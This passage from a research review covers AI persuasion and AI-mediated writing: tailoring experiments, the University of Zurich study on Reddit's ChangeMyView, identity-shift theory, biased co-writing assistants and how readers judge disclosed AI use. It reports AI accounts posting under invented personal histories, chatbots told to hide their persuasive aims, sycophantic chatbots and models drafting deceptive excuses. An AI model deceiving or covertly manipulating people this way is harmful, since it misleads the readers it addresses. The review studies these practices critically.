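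The signals themselves may not have caused the effect. The chatbot received them together with instructions to think about the participant's state, and those instructions alone could have made it more persuasive. It also asked questions less often with sensing, in 68% of its replies compared with 92% without it. People may have found direct statements more convincing than repeated questions.

In a preliminary test, Wei and colleagues asked judges whether they saw emotional adaptation in the chatbot's replies. The judges saw it 99.6% of the time when the chatbot had both signals and instructions, and 15.1% of the time when it had only instructions. The signals therefore affected what the chatbot wrote, but the judges could not tell whether it had inferred anyone's emotions correctly. Sending the chatbot another person's heart rate, with the same instructions, would test that. This would serve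 the same purpose as the falsely tailored messages in the donation experiments.

After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 to 0.33 points. The conversations always came in this order, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could also explain the drop.

### The University of Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView

Most participants in these studies knew they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not. They used accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models.

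The researchers compared three kinds of comment. The model wrote untailored comments after seeing only the post it was answering. For tailored comments, it also used estimates of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model made from the poster's Reddit history. The third kind came from a model fine-tuned on earlier replies that had earned deltas on the forum.

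The researchers' unpublished draft gave these approximate results:

| Author of the comment | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Model with the poster's inferred attributes | 18% |
| Model without them | 17% |
| Model fine-tuned on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

The effect of tailoring is the one-point difference between 18% and 17%. Even if all 1,700 comments counted and the three groups were equal in size, chance could produce a difference of about four points in either direction. The experiment therefore found no clear benefit from tailoring, although it could have missed a small one. Much of the attention went to a different comparison, the claim that AI comments were up to six times as persuasive as human ones.

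The fine-tuned model's poor result agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that imitating successful conversations added little.

A delta is better evidence of persuasion than a rating, because the poster says publicly that their view has changed. But the comparison with ordinary users was unfair. Some of the AI accounts supported their arguments with invented personal histories, including those of a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, which an honest user could not do. Ordinary users' comments also include brief remarks and jokes that were unlikely to earn a delta.

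#### Consent and withdrawal

None of the people who received the comments had agreed to take part, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. In their prompts, the researchers nevertheless told the models that users had given informed consent. They told the forum's moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. The moderators informed users in April 2025, complained to the university, and objected that the researchers had added inferred personal attributes without first going back to the ethics committee.

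The researchers defended the experiment by saying that asking for consent would have made it unrealistic, that a person had checked every comment for harm, and that society needed to know how persuasive such accounts could be. The first point has some force, because people behave differently when they know a study is under way. But the researchers could have studied tailoring without inferring strangers' ethnicity from their posts or inventing a sexual assault. Checking comments for harm also didn't give readers a choice about taking part.

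The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish. Other scientists therefore can't check the data from the one large field test of AI tailoring.

### Tailoring over repeated contact

Most of these experiments involved a single session, when a model has the least information about the reader. The student may write to Lindqvist dozens of times during a doctorate. A model with access to those emails and the replies could learn that Lindqvist answers short requests quickly and ignores long ones, instead of guessing from how professors generally behave.

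How much a model could learn this way depends on how strongly the recipient reacts. Suppose Lindqvist grants 60% of short requests and 50% of long ones. By a standard calculation, the student would need to send nearly 400 emails of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If Lindqvist granted 90% of short requests and 40% of long ones, the student would need only about ten of each. Correspondence with one person can therefore reveal strong preferences but not subtle ones. A company with millions of users could find subtler patterns by pooling data, but these would again describe types of people.

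Repetition alone would not make a small benefit large. Suppose tailoring adds 0.43 points to the effect of each monthly conversation, and 40% of the accumulated gain lasts until the next one. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly this share of a GPT-4o conversation's effect remained after a month. The total gain would level off at about 0.7 points (0.43 + 0.17 + 0.07, and so on). For tailoring to have a large effect over time, it would have to add more to each message than it added to the one before.

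That could happen if the model's inferences about the reader became more accurate, or if the reader came to trust a correspondent who remembered things about them. The opposite could happen if wrong inferences accumulated, as they did in Sun and colleagues' pilot. Readers can also learn to recognize the tailoring. If Lindqvist notices that every request from the student opens with praise for a recent paper, the praise may start to count against the student.

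Gressel and colleagues studied a week of text conversations, which is closer to a real relationship than a ten-minute debate, but they did not include a model that forgot each day's conversation for comparison. Researchers could measure what tailoring adds over time by giving one group an assistant that remembers them and another group the same assistant without a memory, then following both for several months.

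## How tailored writing changes the person who sends it

A student who sends a breezy email may come to feel like a breezy person. Psychologists have studied this kind of change, called an identity shift, since well before language models existed. The people in their experiments wrote their own words, so we don't know how far the findings apply when a model does the writing.

### Why presenting a trait might change the presenter

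Researchers have proposed several causes. According to self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem introduced in 1967, people judge themselves partly by observing their own behaviour, as an outsider would. Someone who has told jokes all evening may conclude that they are funny. In a related process called biased scanning, people who want to describe themselves as outgoing search their memories for parties and skip the evenings at home. The parties are then fresh in their minds when someone asks what they are like.

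Public commitment requires an audience, because people want to seem consistent and so feel bound to an image of themselves that others have seen. *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments* (Gonzales and Hancock, 2008) gives the example of someone who trips on a pavement. They may curse the pavement if the street is empty, but may decide that they are clumsy if they trip in front of a crowd.

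*Self-transformation online through alternative presentations of self* (Walther and Lew, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment by Kelly and Rodriguez that separated public commitment from self-perception. Participants recorded two videos of themselves, one acting introverted and one acting extroverted. The researchers deleted one video in front of them and said that they would make the other public. Participants' views of themselves moved towards the remaining video. They had performed both roles, so observing their own behaviour can't explain the shift.

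### The blog experiment

Gonzales and Hancock tested whether the same thing happens online. They asked 76 students to answer four questions about their lives, such as what they did with friends, while presenting themselves as either extroverts or introverts. They encouraged the students to use real experiences that fitted the role.

Some students posted their answers on a blog with their name, age, home town and dormitory. They pressed "publish" and saw the post appear, and a researcher deleted it immediately afterwards. The others typed their answers anonymously in a text document and believed that only one graduate student would analyse them later. Everyone then privately rated their real personality on ten scales, such as talkative to quiet. Totals could range from 10 (very introverted) to 110 (very extroverted).

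| Setting | Acted introverted | Acted extroverted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public blog | 63.27 | 76.68 | 13.41 |
| Private document | 80.63 | 71.35 | −9.28 |

On the blog, students who acted extroverted rated themselves about 0.7 standard deviations higher than those who acted introverted, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In the private document, those who acted introverted rated themselves higher, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The combined effect of role and setting was medium-sized by convention, with a correlation of 0.29.

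Gonzales and Hancock did not measure personality beforehand, so they inferred the shift by comparing groups of about 19 people. Students who acted introverted rated themselves 17 points lower after using the blog than after using the document, but for those who acted extroverted, the difference was only 5 points and not significant. People who ask a model to make them sound confident or sociable are more like the extroverted group, for whom the evidence is weaker. The students rated themselves immediately after writing, so the shift may have been brief.

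### What the reader's reply adds

In the hyperpersonal model, a recipient's response helps turn a flattering self-presentation into a lasting one. *The Effect of Feedback on Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Communication* (Walther, Liang and colleagues, 2011) tested this by repeating the experiment with 212 students and giving half of them feedback that confirmed their role. The feedback seemed to come from a graduate student at another university in the blog setting, and from a fictitious text-analysis program in the private setting. The table shows students' average ratings of their own extraversion on the 11-point scales.

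| Setting | Acted introverted | Acted extraverted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, feedback | 7.88 | 8.83 | 0.95 |
| Blog, no feedback | 8.50 | 8.62 | 0.12 |
| Private, feedback | 7.49 | 8.69 | 1.20 |
| Private, no feedback | 7.94 | 8.58 | 0.64 |

Walther and colleagues concluded that feedback magnifies identity shift, even when it comes from a computer. The students who got the program's feedback did not feel their writing was more public, so an imagined audience probably doesn't explain the feedback's effect.

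The evidence for feedback is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The main statistical test combined the effect of feedback with the difference between acting extraverted and acting introverted, and that difference alone fitted the results just as well (a correlation of 0.21 either way). Feedback widened the gap between the roles by about 0.7 points on average, but given the published spreads and group sizes, that increase could be due to chance.

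The roles differed by only 0.12 points in the blog without feedback, the closest match to the 2008 experiment, possibly because Walther and colleagues did not have students give their names. If so, being identifiable matters more than being online. The 2008 result may also have been partly due to chance.

### Which presentations fail to stick

Carr, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *An Explication of Identity Shift Theory*, drew on published and unpublished experiments to restate the theory as five propositions:

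1. Presenting oneself selectively through a medium leads to identity shift.
2. The shift is stronger when the public can see the presentation.
3. It is stronger when feedback from others confirms the presentation.
4. The presentation has to connect with the person's existing identity.
5. The person has to see the presented self as someone they could be.

The last two propositions imply that a purely invented self-description won't change the person who writes it. Someone who has never enjoyed a party has no memories that support an outgoing self-description, so biased scanning would find nothing. Walther and Lew are not convinced. In the text-based virtual worlds of the early 1990s, people who played characters of another gender reported that the experience changed them. But those accounts come from interviews and observation, and the players had chosen their characters and often kept them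 for a long time.

Carr and colleagues also concluded that some aspects of personality may resist change. In Valov's master's thesis, *I Contain Multitudes* (2021), 56 people presented themselves as both conscientious and unconscientious. The less conscientious participants came to see themselves as more conscientious, and Valov suggests that people may resist shifting towards negative traits. The 2008 experiment casts some doubt on this, because students who had acted introverted in public gave themselves lower scores on a set of scales that included warm to cold and friendly to unfriendly. Walther and Lew suggest that people may also resist change because they lack memories of showing certain traits.

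### What the theory predicts when a model does the writing

Hancock and colleagues asked in 2020 whether senders would come to feel funnier or more extroverted if AI made their messages sound that way. The proposed causes of identity shift imply different answers. Suppose the student joins a research group and has a model write an introduction for the group's website. The model describes the student as outgoing, and the student posts the text unchanged.

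| Proposed cause | What happens in this case | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | The student only typed a request and approved the result | Weak |
| Biased scanning | The student did not search for memories of being outgoing | Weak |
| Public commitment | The text carries the student's name, and colleagues will expect an outgoing person | Similar to the student's own writing |
| Feedback | Colleagues treat the student as outgoing | Similar, unless the student gives the model the credit |

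The effect on the student should therefore depend on how they use the model. If they have to give it three occasions when they enjoyed company, they still have to search their memory. Editing the text heavily would also give them more of their own behaviour to observe. And if they didn't ask to sound outgoing, the theory may not apply, because it concerns intentional self-presentation. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research on AI and the self, mentions a similar case in which an essay makes an applicant seem more confident than they intended.

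Research on avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual worlds, gives some reason to think that a message can change its sender even if the sender didn't write it. In experiments that Walther and Lew review, people negotiated more assertively when researchers gave them an avatar 10 centimetres taller than the other person's. These people had not designed the avatar or chosen its height, but they were moving and speaking through it, which is more involving than approving a paragraph that a model wrote. Some researchers also think the avatar only brings certain ideas to mind, in which case the effect should soon wear off.

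#### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could ask people to introduce themselves to a real reader as either outgoing or reserved. Some would write the introduction themselves, and others would have a model write it from a few facts. Half of each group would send it under their own name, and half would only save it. Everyone would rate their own extraversion beforehand, immediately afterwards and a month later.

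If identity shift comes from writing the message, people should change less when the model writes it, even if they send it themselves. If the shift comes from public commitment, sending the message should matter and who wrote it should not. The researchers could also have a random half of the readers reply in a way that confirms the trait, to measure the effect of feedback.

A variation on the deleted video would test commitment more directly. A model would write both an outgoing and a reserved introduction for the same person, and the researchers would delete one and send the other. The person would have written neither, so the act of writing could not explain a shift towards the version that was sent.

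If people's own writing produced a gap of 0.7 standard deviations between the roles, as on the 2008 blog, and the model's writing produced half that, the main experiment would need about 1,000 senders for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two gaps. Measuring personality beforehand would reduce that number somewhat.

### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people take on a trait after a language model has presented them as having it. The closest is *Large Language Model Use Impact Locus of Control* (Fu, Antone and colleagues, 2025), in which 462 US adults wrote a summary for a LinkedIn profile, either alone or with one of three versions of GPT-4 that suggested text as they wrote. The first version had no special instructions, the second wrote in an active, first-person style, and the third wrote in a passive, impersonal one. On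 average, the assistant supplied 44% to 60% of the text, depending on the version.

Before and after writing, participants answered four questions about locus of control, which is how far people believe they control what happens to them. Those who wrote alone and those who used AI did not differ significantly. Employed people moved slightly towards feeling in control and people without jobs moved slightly away, but these changes differed by only about 0.08 points on a five-point scale. This comparison also combined all the groups, including the one without AI, so the changes may reflect how it feels to summarise one's career with or without a job.

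The study does not rule out identity shift. Locus of control is a broad belief about life, while a LinkedIn summary mostly describes skills and experience. Participants also answered the questions right after writing their summaries, before anyone could respond.

People can also find that an AI's account of them doesn't fit. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), 28 people read AI rewrites of their own accounts that described their situations more positively. Their ratings of how true the text was to their current self fell by 1.29 points on average on a five-point scale, and some participants toned down assertive or overly positive wording. But some also recognised the person they wanted to be, and found that encouraging. Such a text doesn't satisfy Carr and colleagues' fourth proposition, because it doesn't connect with who the person is now, but it may satisfy the fifth, because it describes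 someone they could become.

Some dating app users who sent AI-written messages dreaded first dates because they would have to be as witty in person. They had evidently not come to see themselves as witty, even though they had sent the messages under their own names and received replies, so public commitment and feedback should have changed how they saw themselves. This evidence comes from only a few people in one set of interviews.

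### Signing text without feeling like its author

The predictions differ most for people who put their names to a text that doesn't feel like theirs, and this seems to be common. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (2023) reports two studies, with 30 and 96 people, in which participants did not consider themselves the owners or authors of AI-generated text but did not publicly name the AI as its author either. Having the model imitate their personal style did not change this, but people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text.

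When a model suggests more text at once, it may improve a message more but leave the sender feeling less like its author. A 2024 study by Dhillon and colleagues, cited in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), found that suggesting whole paragraphs improved the quality of people's writing but reduced their satisfaction and sense of ownership. Suggesting single sentences did not improve quality.

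Many people approve a model's draft with little or no editing. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,501 UK adults gave their views on political propositions, then received an AI-written paragraph to edit until it reflected their opinion. They changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. Some may have left it alone because it already said what they thought, while others may have accepted a public statement that differed slightly from their real opinion.

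Feeling in control of the text is different from feeling like its author. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people who wrote with an opinionated assistant kept a sense of control even when they accepted its suggestions. One participant disagreed with the assistant but accepted a few suggestions anyway, while thinking about how to delete them. Several acknowledged that accepting suggestions could take their writing in a direction they had not intended.

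### Writing assistants that change opinions

There is much better evidence that writing with AI can change what people think about a subject. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant based on GPT-3, a 2020 model. The assistant suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made it argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

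When people wrote with a biased AI assistant, its position affected both what they wrote and what they said in a survey afterwards. Most did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). The article quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

Naaman, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments involving 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026). The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, by about half a point on a five-point scale,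 according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*.

Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News that this was surprising, because similar warnings can protect people against misinformation.

The researchers say that people end up writing the biased view themselves, which can then change their attitudes. This explanation resembles self-perception. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did, which supports the explanation. But Particle.news reports that attitudes shifted even when people did not accept the suggested text. Those people may still have used its ideas in their own words, or the suggestions may have kept them thinking about one side of the question.

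#### Why a changed opinion is not a changed self-concept

Walther and Lew explain the difference with an example about cat food. People who discuss cat food online while pretending to be a cat, and feel more feline afterwards, have undergone an identity shift because their view of themselves has changed. If their own comments only change how they feel about the cat food, that is a change of opinion about a product and not an identity shift.

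The student's opinions or self-concept could change. The student might decide that the department's deadlines are unreasonable after sending a well-argued request for an extension, or start to feel like a calm and organised person after sending a series of calm, organised emails that a model wrote.

The findings about opinions may not carry over to beliefs about oneself. A suggestion about the death penalty can contain an argument that the writer has never considered, and a good argument can persuade someone whoever wrote it. A sentence that calls the student organised gives them no new information, and they can check it against years of missed deadlines. People's opinions on a policy are probably also easier to change than their beliefs about themselves, at least if they have not thought much about the policy.

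### Coming to see oneself as manipulative

Hancock and colleagues also worried that people who use AI to manipulate or deceive might come to see themselves as manipulative or deceptive. Suppose the student was never ill and has a model write a convincing email about flu. Self-perception theory supports the worry, because the student has seen themselves set out to deceive Professor Lindqvist.

Public commitment could have the opposite effect. Lindqvist believes the student is conscientious and has been ill, and may reply with sympathy. The student has publicly committed to being conscientious and the reply confirms it, so the student might feel more trustworthy after the manipulation succeeds. Valov's results suggest that people may also resist seeing themselves in a bad light, and a student who feels little ownership of the email can tell themselves that the model wrote the lie.

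If people do avoid seeing themselves as manipulative in this way, their recipients might be worse off, since someone who feels dishonest has a reason to stop. Researchers could test this by having people use a model to write either honest or misleading messages, then measuring how honest they think they are and whether they cheat when they next have the chance.

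## How recipients judge writers who use or disclose AI

Professor Lindqvist may not suspect that a model helped write the student's email, may wonder whether one did, or may know because the student said so. Zhu and Molnar compared these situations in the experiment in which 647 Americans judged "Alex" by a single email. ChatGPT had written every email, and the researchers varied only what they told participants about it.

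| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing about how Alex wrote the email | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Alex may or may not have used a chatbot | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote it all and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

Each score is the average of ten standardized ratings, such as how sincere, intelligent and trustworthy Alex seemed. A score of 0 is the average for all participants. Knowing that a chatbot had written the email lowered the score by 1.33 compared with a human author, a very large difference (d = 1.69). Raising the possibility that a chatbot had written it lowered the score by only 0.26.

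Zhu and Molnar used these scores to estimate how likely the uncertain participants thought it was that Alex had used AI. If they weighted the two known cases by their probabilities, then:

0.13 = p × (−0.94) + (1 − p) × 0.39

This makes p about 19%. Yet participants guessed on average that 42% of Americans had at some point used a chatbot to write or edit a message. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 19% refers to a chatbot writing one whole email. Still, people seem to know that AI writing is common but don't seem to consider this when they judge a particular email.

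### What hidden use gains the writer

Writers who hide their AI use can also seem better than they would without it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* reports experiments in which UK readers saw political paragraphs without knowing that AI had helped with some of them. In one, 802 readers decided how much of 20p to send to a paragraph's author, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Readers sent AI-assisted writers 1.56p more on average. In another, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved attitudes 1.41 points more on a 0–100 scale.

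The gains in trust and persuasion were larger (2.49p and 2.87 points) when the AI had changed readers' impressions the most. When it had changed them little, the extra trust fell to 0.58p and the extra persuasion disappeared. In the main study, AI made writers seem 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale and about quadrupled the odds that readers took them for native English speakers. Writers whose own paragraphs sounded least confident gained the most.

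### The Replicant Effect

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) studied suspicion of AI-written text before chatbots were in common use, in *How the Perception that Profile Text Was Written by AI Affects Trustworthiness*. They showed people real Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and changed only what the readers believed about who or what had written them.

In the first experiment, 389 people rated the trustworthiness of ten hosts from 0 to 100. One group believed the hosts had written their own profiles. The other watched a short video of an invented AI system and believed it had written all the profiles. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6.

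In the second experiment, 197 people were told that AI had written some of the profiles and hosts had written the rest, but not which ones. They also rated each profile from 1 ("definitely human-written") to 6 ("definitely AI-generated"). Each step towards 6 was associated with 2.5 points less trust in hosts whom earlier readers had found trustworthy, but only 0.8 points less in hosts whom earlier readers had distrusted. The researchers named this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*.

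The third experiment used 15 profiles that other readers thought sounded most like AI and 15 they thought sounded most human. Each of 208 people rated five of each kind. The control group believed hosts had written all the profiles, and the other three groups believed hosts had written some and AI had written others.

| Group | Human-sounding profiles | AI-sounding profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
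| Control | 69.3 | 71.1 | +1.8 |
| Mixed, no labels | 71.5 | 70.3 | −1.3 |
| Mixed, with labels | 71.3 | 68.7 | −2.5 |
| Mixed, readers first guess the author | 69.4 | 66.2 | −3.2 |

Uncertainty about who wrote each profile can't alone explain the effect, because AI-sounding profiles still lost trust when labels removed that uncertainty. The evidence from the group without labels is weaker because much of its trust gap came from higher ratings for human-sounding profiles, and the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses.

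Among readers who guessed the author first, the profiles they considered definitely human scored 78 and those they considered definitely AI scored 62. This 16-point gap probably overstates how much suspicion lowers scores, because readers may also suspect AI when they already dislike a profile.

#### Why the mixture matters

Readers can judge a host for choosing to use an AI tool when only some hosts use it, but they learn nothing about an individual host when every host uses the same one. One participant called profiles written with AI "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

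Readers can react this way without seeing a mixed set. Zhu and Molnar's participants each saw only one email and still judged Alex harshly when they knew about the chatbot, presumably because they expected most people to write their own emails. The penalty was large even though 46% of the participants had recently used AI for messages themselves. It might still fade if nearly everyone used AI and everyone knew it.

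*Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) reports that later studies found similar losses of trust in chats, online dating and email. Schilke and Reimann ran the largest set of experiments, 13 with more than 3,000 people. Disclosing AI use reduced trust whether or not participants already suspected it, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Exceptions include the labelled profile pictures in Long and colleagues' study and a 2024 study, cited in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, in which AI labels did not always make content less credible.

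### Weaker evidence or simple dislike

Readers might think less of someone who sends an AI-assisted apology because they dislike AI, or because the apology is weaker evidence of what the sender is like. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* distinguishes between these explanations by including unpleasant messages, such as blaming or bragging. If readers dislike AI, labeling these messages as AI-assisted should make the sender seem even colder. If readers treat AI-assisted messages as weaker evidence, the label should make the sender seem no colder, and perhaps a little warmer.

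In the first of two studies, 119 people imagined receiving a text from a friend, John, after a community event that one of them had organized went badly. John either apologized or blamed the reader. Half of the texts carried the label "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". Participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write this way, and how likely a cold person would be. The researchers then calculated:

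score = rating for a warm person / (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person)

If a reader gives 8 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score is 0.8, and the text is good evidence that John is warm. A score of 0.5 means the text is no evidence either way. The label moved the score for the apology from 0.75 to 0.50 and the score for the blame from 0.39 to 0.50, although the change for blame was not statistically significant on its own.

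In the second study, 280 people rated John's warmth from 1 to 7 after one of four kinds of message.

| Message | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Bragging | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The drops for thanks and apologies were significant, but the small rises for bragging and blame were not. Even with only about 35 people in each group, the published averages and spreads make a drop of more than about 0.4 points unlikely for bragging or blame. Thanks and apologies lost 0.8 and 1.1 points, so simple dislike can't be the whole explanation. A mild dislike could still have cancelled out a benefit from the weaker evidence.

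John's competence rating, by contrast, fell from 4.70 to 4.09 across all the messages, and the fall did not differ significantly between them. When participants explained why John had used AI, about half of their reasons were that he needed help finding the words, and only 9 of 145 concerned bad character. A label on the student's apology might therefore lead Lindqvist to doubt the student's writing ability as well as how sorry they are.

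### Why love letters cost more than recipes

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six preregistered studies in which Scott Claessens and colleagues asked 3,935 British people what they thought of someone who had handed a task to AI. The tasks ranged from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants generally thought less of people who used AI, but their judgments were much harsher for the personal tasks, where they saw the user as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier.

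The penalty remained even when people were honest about using AI or had a good reason to use it. The researchers attribute this to effort being a sign of how much someone cares. A recipe is useful however little effort it took, but part of the point of a wedding vow is that the speaker worked on it. Collins mentions a newlywed who wrote on Reddit that she was deeply hurt to learn ChatGPT had written her partner's vows.

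Practical tasks such as marking can also show care. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers in Pakistan, 11 of whom did not use AI to encourage or emotionally support students. Several government-school teachers also avoided using it to mark quizzes with answer keys, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's effort.

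The penalty also depends on how much the AI does. Zhu and Molnar cite a 2023 study by Glikson and Asscher in which people found an AI-assisted apology less sincere and were less willing to forgive the sender. The penalty was smaller when the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar. Zhu and Molnar's own experiment tested an AI-written email that Alex had not changed, so its large penalty should not apply to someone who uses AI only to fix punctuation.

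Most of this evidence comes from people judging an imaginary stranger or friend by one message or task. A real friend has years of other evidence about the writer and may not mind that they used AI.

### Who gets suspected

Readers are poor at recognizing AI text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave some participants an unlabelled message written by GPT-4o. Of them, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought AI had, and the rest were unsure.

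Readers often agree on what AI writing looks like, even when they are wrong. Jakesch and colleagues chose human-written profiles that sounded like AI, and a new group of readers also found them more like AI. Readers took a chatty style and personal details as signs of a human author, and lists of irrelevant information as signs of AI. Kadoma and colleagues add that people mistake wordiness and grammatical errors for clues. A model can easily supply chattiness and personal details when asked, so readers who rely on these cues will mainly suspect people who write stiffly without AI.

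Kadoma and colleagues ran three experiments on hiring a freelance marketing writer to test whether people suspect some groups of using AI more than others. Participants saw a name, a photograph and a sample press release, then said whether they suspected AI, how good the writing was and whether they would hire the writer. The experiments compared men with women, Black men with white men, and men with East or Southeast Asian names with white men. In the last comparison, the men with Asian names were meant to seem like foreign nationals, but they also differed from the white men in ethnicity.

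The researchers found some evidence that participants suspected men more than women of using AI, and apparent foreigners more than the white comparison group. They had expected both results because they thought people associate men with technology and assume that non-native speakers need help with English. They found no evidence that ratings of the work or hiring decisions differed between groups.

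Participants gave lower ratings and fewer hiring recommendations to writers they suspected of using AI, whatever group the writer belonged to. Part of the reason may be that participants suspected AI when they thought the writing was poor. If suspicion does lower ratings, it does more harm to groups that readers suspect more often, even if the penalty is the same for every group. AI can make non-native speakers sound like native speakers, but readers who see a foreign name may take good English as a sign of AI.

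Suspicion also varies between readers. In an article excerpted by the University of Michigan, Molnar says university teachers' vigilance about AI can easily "slide into full-on paranoia", so Lindqvist may be much more suspicious than the people who judged Alex.

### Whether a label protects the reader

Labeling a message as AI-written can change what readers think of the sender without making the message less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues gave each of 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, told that it was a human policy expert, or shown no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95% interval: −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly everyone who saw the label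 believed it. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot used the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in tests by Hackenburg and colleagues.

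| What participants saw | Attitude change (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label added little information, because at least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had been talking to a chatbot. The instructions added more, since they revealed which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would argue, and that it was supposed to hide its aim. Participants who saw the instructions argued back more in their minds, found the conversation more manipulative, and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered most, and the disclosure's effect may weaken as people get used to such notices.

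Warnings about an AI do not always reduce its influence, even when they describe what it is doing. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong slightly reduced trust in it (d = −0.18 for moral trust). But compared with people who saw no banner, those who saw this warning felt about as sure that they were in the right and were no more willing to make amends.

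The two studies' results may differ because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice revealed a specific plan, whereas the banner described a possibility. People may also find it easier to resist an argument about policy than reassurance about their own behaviour.

#### Labels on messages from a person

None of these three experiments involved a person sending an AI-assisted message under their own name. If the value of such a message depends on the sender's sincerity, as with the apologies in Glikson and Asscher's study, an AI label should weaken it more than it would weaken a political argument.

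A label on the extension request would help Lindqvist judge how much effort the student put into it, but not whether the student really had flu. A notice like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's would have to reveal the prompt, such as a request to make the student sound humble and hard-working. Lindqvist would find that more useful, but few students would send it.

### Why few people will disclose

People say they prefer openness about AI when they compare open and secret use side by side. In *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023) asked 477 people in the UK to rate both kinds of use for tools that alter someone's text, voice or video. Open use scored 3.41 out of 5 for acceptability and secret use 2.72. When 765 Americans each rated only one kind, the difference was 3 points out of 100 and not quite statistically significant.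 The Americans also rated other people as much more likely than themselves to use such tools (71 against 40 out of 100). People who believe that everyone else uses AI may see little reason to be the only ones who disclose it.

Zhu and Molnar's scores give a rough idea of the incentive to hide AI use. Alex scored 0.43 when participants knew nothing about the chatbot and −0.94 when they knew it had written everything, so disclosure lowered the score by 1.37. If getting caught lowered it by twice as much, because the reader also felt deceived, hiding would still give Alex a higher score on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 50%. If getting caught lowered it by three times as much, the threshold would be about 33%. Readers who can't recognize AI text are unlikely to catch writers that often from a single email.

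Alex scored no better when participants knew that Alex had written every word than when they knew nothing about how the text was written. This gives people who write their own messages little reason to say so, although if enough of them did, readers might start to treat silence as an admission of AI use. Anyone can also falsely claim to have written their own messages.

Making disclosure compulsory would not remove the penalty, but honest writers would no longer be the only ones penalized. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reports that Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The same paper describes research on news in which detailed disclosures reduced trust and subscriptions, even though readers said they preferred the detail.

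Senders might do better by disclosing what they did themselves. The teachers Farooq and colleagues interviewed took a disclosure as information about whether a colleague had checked the work. "I wrote this and used AI to fix my English" addresses that concern, although the reader has to trust that it is true. Glikson and Asscher's results suggest that it would also hurt the sender less than admitting that AI generated the whole message.

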